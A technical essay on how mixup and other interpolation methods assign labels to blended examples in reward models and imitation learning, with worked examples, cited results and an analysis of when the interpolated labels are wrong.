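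Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for passing a cyclist at or above a safety limit of 1.5 metres, and 0 for passing any closer. An equal blend of a pass at 2 metres and one at 0.5 metres is a pass at 1.25 metres, which has a mixed label of 0.5 but a true reward of 0. If the safe pass has a weight of 0.7 instead, the blend is at 1.55 metres, with a mixed label of 0.7 and a true reward of 1. The error is largest just below the limit, where mixup gives an unsafe pass a label of about two thirds.

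Suppose accuracy and readability are good only together, so that an answer's reward is $uv$, where $u$ is its accuracy and $v$ its readability, both between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the bread-and-cheese utility. An accurate but unreadable answer, $(1,0)$, and a readable but false one, $(0,1)$, both have a reward of 0. Their midpoint, $(0.5,0.5)$, gets a mixed label of 0, but its true reward is 0.25. The same point is also the midpoint of $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, which have rewards of 1 and 0, so mixing those gives it a label of 0.5. The training set can therefore contain the same item with two different labels, neither of them right. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) warns of such contradictions and proposes a local version of mixup to avoid them.

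### Strict priority and Debreu's result

Suppose that a person always prefers the safer of two items and considers helpfulness only when they are equally safe. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Write each item as (safety, helpfulness) and take two comparisons:

- $(0.6,\,0)$ against $(0.5,\,1)$, where the first item wins on safety, so the label is 1, and
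- $(0.5,\,0)$ against $(0.5,\,1)$, where safety is equal and the second item wins on helpfulness, so the label is 0.

Blending them with a weight of 0.1 on the first comparison gives $(0.51,\,0)$ against $(0.5,\,1)$. Mixup labels this pair 0.1. The first item is slightly safer, so the person would always choose it, and the true label is 1. The same holds for any positive weight.

However, ranking a blend below the winner and above the loser is always correct for these preferences. If the winner is safer than the loser, the blend's safety is in between. If they are equally safe, the blend is just as safe, and its helpfulness is in between.

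But no reward model can represent lexicographic preferences exactly when safety and helpfulness vary continuously. Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that, roughly, every complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function. Lexicographic preferences are complete and transitive but not continuous. An item with helpfulness 0 beats $(0.5,1)$ if its safety is above 0.5 by any amount, but loses if its safety is exactly 0.5.

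No real-valued utility function, continuous or not, can represent these preferences. Suppose some function $r$ did. At every safety level $s$, $r(s,1)$ would be higher than $r(s,0)$, leaving a gap between them. Gaps for different safety levels could not overlap, because every item at the higher level beats every item at the lower one. Each gap contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each safety level would have a different fraction. That is impossible because the safety levels are all the real numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot be listed in a sequence as fractions can.

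A real dataset is finite, so a large enough weight on safety will always rank its items correctly. If safety comes in steps of 0.1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, the reward $20s+h$ is enough, because one step of safety adds 2 and helpfulness adds at most 1. This reward gives the right order in both of the comparisons above. But the blended pair differs in safety by only 0.01, which adds just 0.2. The first item gets a reward of 10.2 and the second gets 11, so the order is wrong. A larger weight would correct this pair, but smaller mixing ratios produce smaller differences in safety, and no weight is large enough for all of them.

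### When a blend lands on a real example

A wrong label matters less if the blend is unlike any input the model will receive. Most arrays of pixels are not pictures of anything. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, called the thin region of valid examples the data manifold. A blend outside this region has no true label, so mixup's label can't contradict one. But a blend can also land inside the region, on a real example with a different label, which they called manifold intrusion. In their illustration, an equal blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 looks like an 8. Mixup labels it half 1 and half 5, even though the dataset contains real 8s much like it.

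The proof that this breaks mixup's assumption starts from the premise that every real picture belongs to exactly one class. A blend of two classes has a split label, so if the blend is also a real picture, its label must be wrong, and a model cannot fit both that label and the original data.

At its default setting, mixup did not reduce the error on four of the eight datasets that Guo and colleagues tried. It raised the error from 0.52% to 0.57% on handwritten digits and from 53.0% to 54.9% on low-resolution ImageNet photographs. Their own method, AdaMixUp, trains one network to choose a range of mixing ratios for each pair of images. It trains a second network to tell blends from real images, which helps the first learn to avoid intrusion. AdaMixUp had a lower error than both ordinary training and mixup on all eight datasets. Much of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from the second network. Without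 it, the error rose from 21.0% to 24.8%, close to the 25.6% of ordinary training.

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, worked out when mixup's best solution also fits the original data. Their example of failure has the same shape as the salt preference. Three training points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the ends. Blends of the two ends land on or near the middle point with the wrong label. With $\alpha=1$, a small network trained with mixup gave the middle point a 0.16 probability of belonging to the ends' class, so it still classified the point correctly. With $\alpha=32$, which makes most blends close to half and half, the probability rose to 0.60 and the network misclassified the point. They also built similar datasets on which mixup fails at $\alpha=1$.

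Chidambaram and colleagues also proved that if no training point lies on a straight line between a point of another class and any other training point, the best mixup solution among very flexible functions classifies every original point correctly and is continuous there. Such exact alignment is rare in images. With $\alpha=1024$, which makes nearly every blend a midpoint, networks still fitted the original training images of three standard datasets to within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary training. In a sample of blends from each dataset, even the closest image of a third class was much too far from its blend for their labels to conflict, given how steeply such networks' outputs can change. They took this as evidence against intrusion as the explanation for mixup's poor results at high $\alpha$ on these datasets.

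Their evidence comes from images with hundreds or thousands of pixel values, where a blend of real pictures can easily look like no real picture. But when preferences concern only a few meaningful quantities, every blend is a real option that people have opinions about. For example, any amount of salt between none and too much makes a possible soup, and a car could pass at any distance between 0.5 and 2 metres.

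### Mixup as a regularizer

Models can benefit from training on wrong labels. Several researchers have explained mixup's success by saying it acts as a regularizer, which means it keeps the model from following the noise in its training data as closely.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on altered data. The alteration has two steps:

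1. Move every example, and its label, part of the way towards the average of the dataset.
2. Add random noise with a mean of zero to both. The noise in the label is correlated with the noise in the example.

With $\alpha=1$, the first step keeps 75% of the distance from the average. In a dataset with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, the labels become 0.875 and 0.125. This is label smoothing, an older technique for reducing overconfidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.875 gives the margin a finite target of 1.95.

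The noise in the second step acts roughly like a penalty on the model's slope and curvature. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derived a simpler version, in which the mixup loss is the ordinary loss plus a small remainder and three terms that depend on the model's first and second derivatives at the training examples. For logistic regression, the penalty applies to slopes in the directions in which the data vary. They used this penalty to bound the gap between the loss on training data and on new data. The main part of the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $k$ is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. The comparable bound for ridge regression uses the total number of coordinates instead of $k$. If data with 1,000 coordinates vary in only 10 directions, the mixup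 bound is a tenth as large.

This argument holds even if the mixed labels are wrong. But the bound limits only the gap between training and test loss, so a higher training loss can still raise the test loss. If the true reward has a sharp peak, a penalty on slope and curvature can stop the model from fitting it, which raises the training loss.

How much a false label matters also depends on the model. Carratino and colleagues showed that mixup doesn't change the best fit for a linear model with squared error. A more flexible model can do worse with mixup. In an example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, the data follow $y=x^2$ exactly and the model can represent that curve. Ordinary training finds the curve, but mixup moves the model away from it, because the average of the squares of two different numbers is larger than the square of their average.

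*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou et al., 2023) provides direct evidence that mixup's gains do not depend on the label changing in proportion to the input. It used different mixing ratios for the inputs and the labels, and performance was similar to that of standard mixup. The question is still open. *Position* (2026), an essay on how to judge machine-learning research, treats the idea that mixup makes models roughly linear between examples as a heuristic, and proposes testing it by tracking a model's outputs along the paths between real examples.

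The regularization is only partial and has a drawback. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), networks also had to predict a random label for each training image, which they could do only by memorizing it. Stronger mixup reduced this memorization, but a substantial amount remained even at $\alpha=10$. Pinto and colleagues (2022) found in *Using Mixup as a Regularizer Can Surprisingly Improve Accuracy & Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that standard mixup made networks much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, possibly because the networks became uncertain about everything. A reward model with that weakness would be less able to flag outputs unlike those people had judged.

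### The bias and variance defence

A method can rest on a false assumption and still reduce error. For an estimate $\hat r$ of a true reward $r$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat r-r)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-r\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat r).$$

The first part is the squared bias, the error that remains however much data one collects. The second is the variance, the error due to chance in which judgments were collected. A false vicinal assumption adds bias, but blending also bases each estimate on more people's judgments, which reduces the variance. With few data, the variance is the larger problem.

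The salt preference illustrates the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose that people rate three soups, with salt levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that each rating is the true reward plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. (Ratings keep the arithmetic shorter than comparisons would.) We can estimate the middle soup's reward by averaging its own ratings, or by averaging that result with the mixed label from the two extremes. The mixed label is too low by 0.25, so the second estimate has a bias of −0.125, which adds 0.0156 to its expected squared error at any sample size. However, its variance is three eighths that of the first estimate.

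| Ratings per soup | Squared error, own ratings only | Squared error, with the mixed label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

With two ratings per soup, using the false label halves the error. With ten ratings, the error is the same with or without it, and with fifty, using the false label more than triples the error.

The break-even point depends heavily on how far apart the blended items are, because the squared bias grows with the fourth power of that distance. If the outer soups had salt levels of 0.3 and 0.7, the mixed label would help until each soup had about 390 ratings.

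Reward models are mostly used to rank items, however, and lower squared error does not guarantee better ranking. With two ratings per soup and normally distributed errors, the middle soup ranks above the unsalted soup 69% of the time when its estimate uses only its own ratings. Adding the mixed label reduces this to 65%, even though it halves the squared error. The label pulls the estimate for the best soup towards the estimates for the two worst. This halves the expected difference between the middle soup and the unsalted one but reduces the random variation in that difference by only about a third. With more ratings, both methods improve, but the one using the mixed label still ranks the two soups correctly less often. The mixed label can improve comparisons with items outside the blend. For a burnt soup with a reward of −1, the chance of ranking the middle soup above it rises from 97.7%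 to 98.3%.

Recent theory on data augmentation in general is more favourable. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) analyses models that learn a weighted sum of fixed random features. Augmentation reduced the variance but barely changed the bias at the strengths practitioners use. The bias rose markedly only when the augmentation was unrealistically strong. The paper's explanation is that these models could not represent the true function even without augmentation, so the added bias was small compared with the bias they already had. This makes the result less reassuring for a reward model that could have learned the peak in the salt preference.

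*On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) proves a bound on the excess error of classifiers trained on a mixture of real data and data from a generative model. One part of the error comes from limited data. The other comes from the generator's inaccuracy and depends on the proportion of generated data. Collecting more real examples reduces the first part, but it doesn't reduce the second unless the proportion of generated data falls or the generator improves, which matches the last row of the table.

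*High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) derives exact formulas for bias and variance in linear models trained on real and synthetic data, but it assumes that the same coefficients link features to labels in both. Mixed labels violate that assumption when the reward is curved, so the formulas don't apply to mixup in that case.

### Long training and small datasets

If wrong labels behave like noise, a network should learn the general pattern first and fit the noise later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found this order of learning in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*. They proved that mixup must mislabel some blends unless the true class probabilities are linear in the input. For a strongly convex target, they showed that the error is at least proportional to $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the squared distance between the two examples. The salt function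 is such a target turned upside down, and the formula given earlier for its error has the same form, with the largest errors at half-and-half blends.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, the test accuracy of a network trained with mixup began to fall after about 200 passes through the data and kept falling up to 1,600. Ordinary training did not show this decline. The decline also occurred with mixup on CIFAR-100. Turning mixup off partway through prevented it, if the switch came neither too early nor too late. But in a regression test with 20 examples, mixup had a lower test error than ordinary training even though its error eventually rose, so mixed labels that do harm late in training can still help overall.

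The decline began earlier with smaller datasets, which complicates the claim that mixup helps most when data are scarce. Guo and colleagues also found that mixup reduced the error when they used all the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images, but with a fifth of the images it increased the error from 7.7% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.5% to 29.4% on CIFAR-100. They trained for 400 passes, so overtraining may be part of the reason. Scarce data make variance a bigger problem, but they also make a network more likely to fit the wrong labels if training goes on too long. A reward model trained for only a few passes would probably stop well before that happens.

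### Blending only similar labels

One can also try to avoid the worst labels by choosing which examples to blend. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *C-Mixup*, did this for regression, where the label is a number. They gave the example of predicting an object's orientation from a picture, where blending two random pictures can produce an arbitrarily wrong angle. C-Mixup still picks pairs at random but favours those with similar labels. The probability of pairing example $i$ with example $j$ is proportional to

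$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i-y_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how similar the labels have to be. Across eleven datasets, Yao and colleagues reported average improvements of about 5% to 7% over the best earlier method, depending on the type of test.

They also proved that C-Mixup can have a lower error than both standard mixup and a version that pairs examples with similar inputs. The theorem assumes that the label is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features, plus noise, and it shows only that C-Mixup has the advantage for some distribution of the data. If the label always rises along one direction, items with similar labels are also close together in that direction, so the curve between them is nearly straight.

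When preferences have an ideal point, similar labels no longer imply similar items. The unsalted soup and the oversalted soup have the same reward, so C-Mixup treats them as a perfect match. With $\sigma=0.1$, it would pair the unsalted soup with the oversalted one about 23 times as often as with the ideal one. Mixup mislabels the half-and-half blend of the unsalted and oversalted soups more than any other blend.

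The hard labels in ordinary preference data record which response won but not by how much, so C-Mixup would treat a narrow win and an overwhelming one the same. To blend only comparisons with similar margins, a researcher would need ratings, repeated votes or estimates from an existing reward model.

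## Averaging trajectories between a learner and an expert

A comparison records which of two trajectories is better but not by how much, so a researcher who wants to assign rewards to averages of the two must get the numbers another way. In rank-game, a method for training simulated robots, Sikchi and colleagues choose to give the worse trajectory a reward of 0, the better one a reward of 10, and averages of the two rewards in between. They also state a condition under which the resulting rankings are true.

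Rank-game is a method for imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's example instead of a written reward. In the main experiments, the learner has access to the states the expert passes through but not the expert's actions. Training alternates between two steps. First, the learner adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward from a reward model. Then the reward model trains to rank the expert's behaviour above the learner's attempts.

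The method assumes that the expert is better than the learner, and no person compares them. In the experiments, the expert is a program that Sikchi and colleagues trained on the task's true reward until it stopped improving. If the learner outperforms the expert, the original ranking becomes false, and the rankings of the blends can too.

### The ranking loss

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the margin between two whole trajectories. Rank-game instead sets a target for every state:

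$$L_k(f)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{learner}}\bigl[f(s)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{expert}}\bigl[(f(s)-k)^2\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the reward model. The loss is smallest when the learner's states score 0 and the expert's score $k$. A hard label under Bradley–Terry pushes the margin up without limit, but here a gap larger than $k$ raises the loss.

Some states occur in both trajectories and so have both targets. The best prediction for such a state is the average of its targets, weighted by how often each party visits it:

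$$f^*(s)=\frac{k\,p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_L(s)} .$$

With $k=10$, a state that the expert visits three times as often as the learner scores 7.5, and one that both visit equally often scores 5. The score therefore measures how typical a state is of the expert compared with the current learner, not how good the state is. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, every state scores 5.

Sikchi and colleagues prove that if both training steps nearly succeed, the learner's performance is within a fixed distance of the expert's. The guarantee tightens as $k$ grows, but in their tests intermediate values worked better than large ones, and $k=10$ worked best.

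### Ranking the averages

The automatic rankings add blends to this loss. Writing $\lambda$ for the weight on the expert, the procedure is:

1. Take one trajectory from the learner, $\tau_L$, and one of the same length from the expert, $\tau_E$.
2. Average them state by state, first with first and second with second: $\tau_\lambda=\lambda\tau_E+(1-\lambda)\tau_L$.
3. Give every state in the blend the target $\lambda k$.

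With $k=10$ and three evenly spaced blends, the proportionate targets are 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The main experiments used five blends and a different spacing, in which the target rises quickly near the learner and more slowly near the expert. For three blends, that spacing would give the values in the last column.

| Weight on the expert | Proportionate target | Target with the uneven spacing |
|---|---|---|
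| 0 (learner) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 1 (expert) | 10 | 10 |

Sikchi and colleagues chose the uneven spacing because the learner needed less practice with it. That is a reason to use that spacing, but it doesn't show whether the expert would value the midpoint at 6.2.

Contradictory targets are common. If the learner and the expert start in the same position, every average of the two is also that position. That state then has the targets 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, and the best the reward model can do is predict 5.

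### When the rankings are true

If the expert's reward is linear in the observations, the condition mentioned earlier, the blends rank in order of their weight on the expert. The proportionate spacing is then also correct, rather than the uneven one.

The standard simulated walking tasks come fairly close to meeting the condition. Their rewards consist largely of forward speed, which is one of the numbers the robot observes, so that part averages correctly. The tasks usually also penalize effort, and several add a bonus for not falling over, which does not average correctly because it depends on a threshold.

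Even with a linear reward, the targets are correct only for whole trajectories. An expert's first step from a standstill gets the same target of 10 as its fastest stride. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a target at every state does not guarantee that the reward model will rank the trajectories in the intended order. In their tests with randomly generated sets of states, the order almost always held when there were many possible states, but it held less often as they added more rankings.

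### Two ways around an obstacle

Linearity fails badly when there are two good ways to do something. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* that the average of a detour to the left of an obstacle and a detour to the right runs into the obstacle. They are writing about robots that copy demonstrations by regression, where the best-fitting action is the mean of the demonstrated ones, but averaged trajectories have the same problem.

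Suppose a post with a radius of 1 metre stands in the way. The expert passes 1.5 metres to the left of its centre. The learner is slower and passes 1.5 metres to the right. Blends that give the expert a weight of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 pass 0.75 metres to the right of the centre, through the centre, and 0.75 metres to the left. All three hit the post, yet their targets are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, while the learner's safe path has a target of 0. Anyone who wants to avoid collisions would rank the three blends below both original paths.

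Wrong scores for the states inside a solid post can do harm, even though nothing can enter the post. A reward model that fits these targets rises steadily from the right of the post to the left, so a learner on the right would score more by moving towards the post than by keeping clear of it.

*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) notes that paths on opposite sides of an obstacle cannot be deformed into one another without crossing it. Any continuous series of blends from one path to the other, even a curved one, must therefore include a collision. Both navigation methods have the robot choose a side.

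### Timing and impossible states

Averaging state by state also assumes that the tenth state of one trajectory corresponds to the tenth state of the other. Suppose two robots walk equally well at the same speed but half a stride apart, so one has its left leg 20 degrees forward whenever the other has it 20 degrees back. Averaging them equally gives a motion in which both legs hang straight down the whole time while the body moves forward at full speed. A reward that counts only speed would rank this blend correctly, but no robot could move that way.

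The trajectories also have to be the same length. When a learner falls, as often happens early in training, its attempt ends early, and Sikchi and colleagues fill the remaining steps with a placeholder state that is not a posture. If the learner falls after 100 steps of a 1,000-step task, 900 steps of each blend mix one of the expert's postures with this placeholder.

Some evidence on how much impossible states hurt performance comes from methods that blend a robot's recorded experience when the true reward is known. In *Neighborhood Mixup Experience Replay*, Sander, Schwarting and colleagues (2022) compared blending any two recorded moments with blending only neighbours, moments in which the robot's state and action were similar. On the simulated Ant task, blending any pair gave an average score of 2,361 over four runs, compared with 4,347 for blending only neighbours and 2,005 for no blending.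 Blending only neighbours beat blending any pair on all five tasks in that comparison. On a swimming task, blending any pair reduced the score from 131 without blending to 43. The scores varied a lot between runs, but differences of this size are hard to explain by chance alone.

Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*. They assume that a robot's motion changes smoothly with its state and action, and bound the error that blended data can introduce. The bound grows with the distance between the original and blended states. Their blends of random pairs of walking episodes drifted away from the recorded data, while blends of neighbouring states stayed close to it.

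Rank-game blends what the learner and the expert are doing at the same moment, and early in training they are probably far apart. The blends should become more realistic as the learner improves, provided that it follows the expert's route at the same pace.

### Results on simulated robots

Sikchi and colleagues tested two variants of rank-game on locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one expert trajectory per task. In the policy-led variant, the reward model trains almost to convergence on only the learner's latest trajectories. In the reward-led variant, it trains on all of the learner's trajectories so far, so it changes more slowly.

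The table gives average scores over five runs after 2 million simulated steps, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100. It includes f-IRL, one of the strongest earlier methods, which trains the learner to match how often the expert visits each state. The last two columns come from versions of rank-game with an older loss, which maximises how far the expert's reward exceeds the learner's and cannot use ranked blends.

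| Task | f-IRL | Rank-game, policy-led | Rank-game, reward-led | Older loss, policy-led | Older loss, reward-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 97.5 | 87.1 | 99.3 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 94.1 | 101.1 | 90.7 | 96.8 |
| Walker | 101.2 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 75.6 | 94.4 |
| Ant | 71.2 | 98.9 | 93.2 | 82.4 | 78.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.9 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 91.3 |

Rank-game did much better than f-IRL on Ant and Humanoid, the two tasks with the most complicated bodies. f-IRL did better than both variants of rank-game on Walker, and better than the policy-led variant on Hopper, where that variant's scores varied widely between runs. Rank-game also needed less practice than most of the earlier methods.

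With the older loss, rank-game scored 94.5 and 91.3 on Humanoid, so most of its lead over f-IRL on that task does not depend on blending. On Ant, rank-game scored 15 to 17 points higher than the same variant with the older loss. But changing the loss also removed the blends, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from each change.

An experiment in the appendix does separate them. Sikchi and colleagues kept all the settings of the policy-led variant and removed only the automatic rankings. The learner then needed more practice, and its progress varied more from run to run, so the blends did help. In their summary of all such tests, however, Sikchi and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the new loss, the limited range of the reward and the timing of the updates. They call the gains from the blends and the spacing of the targets "relatively small improvements".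 Their project web page says that the blends significantly improve learning efficiency, but the appendix is the better guide because it compares the blends with the other parts of the method.

Another test in the appendix replaced trajectory averaging with other ways of smoothing the reward model. One of these blended randomly chosen states of the learner and the expert, ignoring when they occurred. Averaging whole trajectories led to faster and steadier learning than any alternative. Pairing states by time therefore seems better than pairing them at random, even though it can produce the gliding robot described above.

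These experiments measure how well the learner imitates the expert, but not whether the blends are ranked where the expert's reward would put them. Sikchi and colleagues also report that the reward functions they learned were not robust or reusable. The blends can therefore be useful in training even if we learn little from them about what the expert values.

### Where the automatic rankings failed

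Two harder tasks show the limits of the blends. In Pen, a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a given orientation, and in Door, a robot arm has to open a door. Success is rare in both, and the robot gets little indication that it is close to succeeding. A reward that depends on success has a threshold, like the safety limit for passing a cyclist, so the linearity condition does not hold.

With automatic rankings alone, rank-game failed to solve either task even after long training. When Sikchi and colleagues added ten trajectories from another program's training run, ranked by the true reward, the learner came close to the expert's performance. In Door, it still did so when they reversed 60% of the rankings at random, which suggests that even rough information about real attempts was enough. An earlier method that learned only from such rankings failed on both tasks, even with fifty of them.

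The ten trajectories were real attempts by a program, ranked by their true reward. The blends contain no information beyond the two trajectories they come from and the assumption about what lies between them. Sikchi and colleagues write that automatic rankings "can only help by making the reward landscape easier to optimize", whereas rankings of other attempts can give the learner information about outcomes it has not seen.

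### Interpolation without averaging two trajectories

Robotics researchers had already applied mixup to reward learning. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) trains a classifier to recognise success in camera images and uses its output as the reward. Mixup made this output change more gradually between failure and success, which made the reward easier to learn from.

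*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) also produces rankings automatically, but without blended states. It adds increasing amounts of noise to a robot's behaviour and ranks the noisier attempts lower. The robot carries out every attempt, so every state is possible. The method assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse. This assumption can also be false, but it doesn't involve averages.

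Several methods published after Rank-game (2022) interpolate more cautiously. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) interpolates only the reward. It takes two states on the same real trajectory, both of which the model can confidently place relative to the goal, and gives the states between them intermediate values. This creates no new states, but it assumes that progress between the two is smooth, so a robot that takes a wrong turn and comes back would get credit for the detour.

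*FlowPRO* (2026), also part of the robot system in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), starts from a state on the worse of two trajectories and finds the closest point on the better one, so the two need not be aligned in time. It then builds a movement from the worse trajectory to the better one, using a smooth curve for position, a rotation for orientation and a straight line for the gripper's opening. This movement becomes the preferred action, and what the robot did next on the worse trajectory becomes the rejected one. The method must assume that rejoining the better trajectory is better than staying on the worse one, but it need not assign a value to anything in between. It trains the robot's controller directly on these preferences, without a reward model.

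*MinInter* (2026) studies systems that make new robot demonstrations by joining pieces of old ones and filling the gaps with interpolated movements. More interpolation could make the trained robot perform worse. Choosing the source demonstrations that needed the least interpolation gave better data and better imitation.

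## Mixing and cropping comparisons of robot behaviour

Rank-game starts by assuming that the expert ranks above the learner. Other methods start from pairs of robot clips that people have judged, like those Christiano and colleagues collected, and try to learn more from each judgment. *Mixing Corrupted Preferences for Robust and Feedback-Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) blends whole comparisons, including their labels, so that wrong labels do less damage. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) cuts shorter clips out of the judged ones and keeps the label.

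### Blending comparisons that contain mistakes

People make mistakes when they compare robot clips, especially early in training, when both clips may show a robot flailing on the floor. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which PEBBLE, a widely used method for training robots from comparisons, lost about a fifth of its performance when a tenth of the preferences were wrong.

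Heo and colleagues apply mixup to pairs of comparisons, which dilutes each false label. Suppose someone prefers clip A to clip B but presses the wrong button, so the comparison is labelled 0 instead of 1. If mixup gives this comparison a weight of 0.3 and blends it with a correct one labelled 1, the blended label is 0.7. It would have been 1 without the mistake, so the error shrinks from 1 to 0.3.

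A blended label can still be wrong even when blending dilutes the human mistakes. Averaging segments state by state can produce impossible postures, and averaging correct labels is not the same as averaging margins. The calculations below leave out these problems and measure only the error from human mistakes, by comparing each blended label with the one mixup would have produced from correct answers.

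Xie and colleagues object that false preferences "can propagate through the augmentation process" and make the learned reward worse. A single false comparison can indeed end up in many blends. If a share $e$ of the labels is false and the mistakes are independent, a blend of two random comparisons avoids them only when both labels are correct, which has a probability of $(1-e)^2$. The share of blends containing at least one false label is therefore

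$$1-(1-e)^2=2e-e^2 ,$$

which is nearly twice the original error rate when errors are rare.

But each false label now counts for less. Each of the two comparisons in a blend has an average weight of one half and is false with probability $e$, so the average error in the blended label is at most $\tfrac12 e+\tfrac12 e=e$. It is slightly lower if some mistakes wrongly favour the first clip and others the second, because two opposite mistakes in the same blend partly cancel. The last column of the table assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally common and that every mixing ratio is equally likely.

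| False labels before blending | Blends with at least one false label | Average error before blending | Average error after blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 36% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 51% | 0.30 | 0.28 |

At an error rate of 30%, just over half of the blends contain a mistake, but the average error falls a little. The average squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, falls by a third.

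Blending does not add a bias either. Suppose people who answer carefully pick the first clip with probability $p$. If a fraction $e$ of answers are flipped at random, the probability becomes $(1-2e)p+e$. At $p=0.88$ and $e=0.2$, this is 0.73, which still favours the first clip. The same formula applies to a blended label, because the blend is a weighted average of the two labels. With enough data, independent mistakes would therefore make the preferences look weaker without reversing them, as long as fewer than half the answers are false.

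The number of contaminated blends matters more for some methods than for others. Xie and colleagues keep a set of candidate reward functions and discard those that conflict with people's answers. In the basic version of their method, a single false answer permanently eliminates the true reward function, so they allow for a certain share of false answers. With a batch of ten comparisons and an allowance of 20%, they keep every reward function that agrees with at least eight answers. Doubling the number of comparisons that contain a mistake would be a serious problem for such a method. A reward model that minimizes an average loss is much less sensitive to the count, because a small error in a label moves its target only a little.

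The experiments that accompany the objection do not test whether blending spreads mistakes or softens them, because Xie and colleagues compared their method only with a baseline modelled on PEBBLE, which has no protection against mistakes and does no blending. In a simulated walking task, raising the share of false answers from zero to 30% reduced the baseline's score from 444 to 277 and their own method's score from 459 to 417. These results are good evidence that mistakes hurt an unprotected reward model and that their method limits the harm.

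### Why blending may stop a network from memorising mistakes

Even if random mistakes leave the order of preferences intact on average, they do a lot of damage, partly because a robot dataset may have only a few hundred comparisons, too few for the mistakes to average out. A large network can fit every comparison, including the false ones.

In ordinary training, the network is trained on a mislabelled comparison in the same form on every pass through the data. It can fit the error by changing the reward sharply only around those two clips, and with a hard label, making that change larger keeps lowering the loss.

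With mixup, the false comparison has a different partner and a different weight each time. Most blends are some distance from the original clips, so a sharp change in the reward around those clips no longer helps much. To fit the blends, the network would have to change the reward along the lines from the false comparison to all the others, and those lines pass through regions where correct comparisons also affect the reward. The targets are also milder, but only if the order of the clips varies. When the false comparison has a label of 1 and a weight of 0.6, and its partner has a label of 0, the blended label is 0.6 and the loss is smallest at a margin of only 0.41. If the chosen clip is always stored first, every blended label is 1.

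Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for image classifiers. They expected larger values of $\alpha$ to make memorisation harder by putting the blends farther from the training examples. In their tests with random labels, mixup worked best with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, so mixup alone did not remove all of the harm. A randomly labelled picture is also a simpler case than a comparison of two robot clips, where the reward model must assign a reward to every time step.

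### Tests with unreliable annotators

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don’t Trust, or Flip*, came closer to testing the objection. They compared the method of Heo and colleagues with several others, using four simulated annotators who each labelled different pairs of clips. Three were reliable, and the fourth either gave the wrong answer every time or answered at random.

With one annotator always wrong, a quarter of the labels are false. If the method pairs comparisons at random, about 44% of its blends contain at least one false label. Under these conditions, PEBBLE failed to learn a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, while the blending method did better. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that blending spreads the mistakes and so does worse than doing nothing about them.

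The result with the random annotator was less favourable. About an eighth of all labels were false, and 23% of random blends would contain at least one. All the methods did better than before, but blending and PEBBLE did significantly worse than the other two methods for handling unreliable labels. This is surprising, because blending should handle scattered, random mistakes best. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, Hosseini and colleagues found little difference between their method and the others when one annotator answered at random.

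One of the two better methods was *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which tries to filter out false comparisons. It can also reverse a label that strongly conflicts with the reward model's prediction. This avoids mixing good labels with bad ones, but it relies on the reward model to distinguish them, and early in training the model has learned very little.

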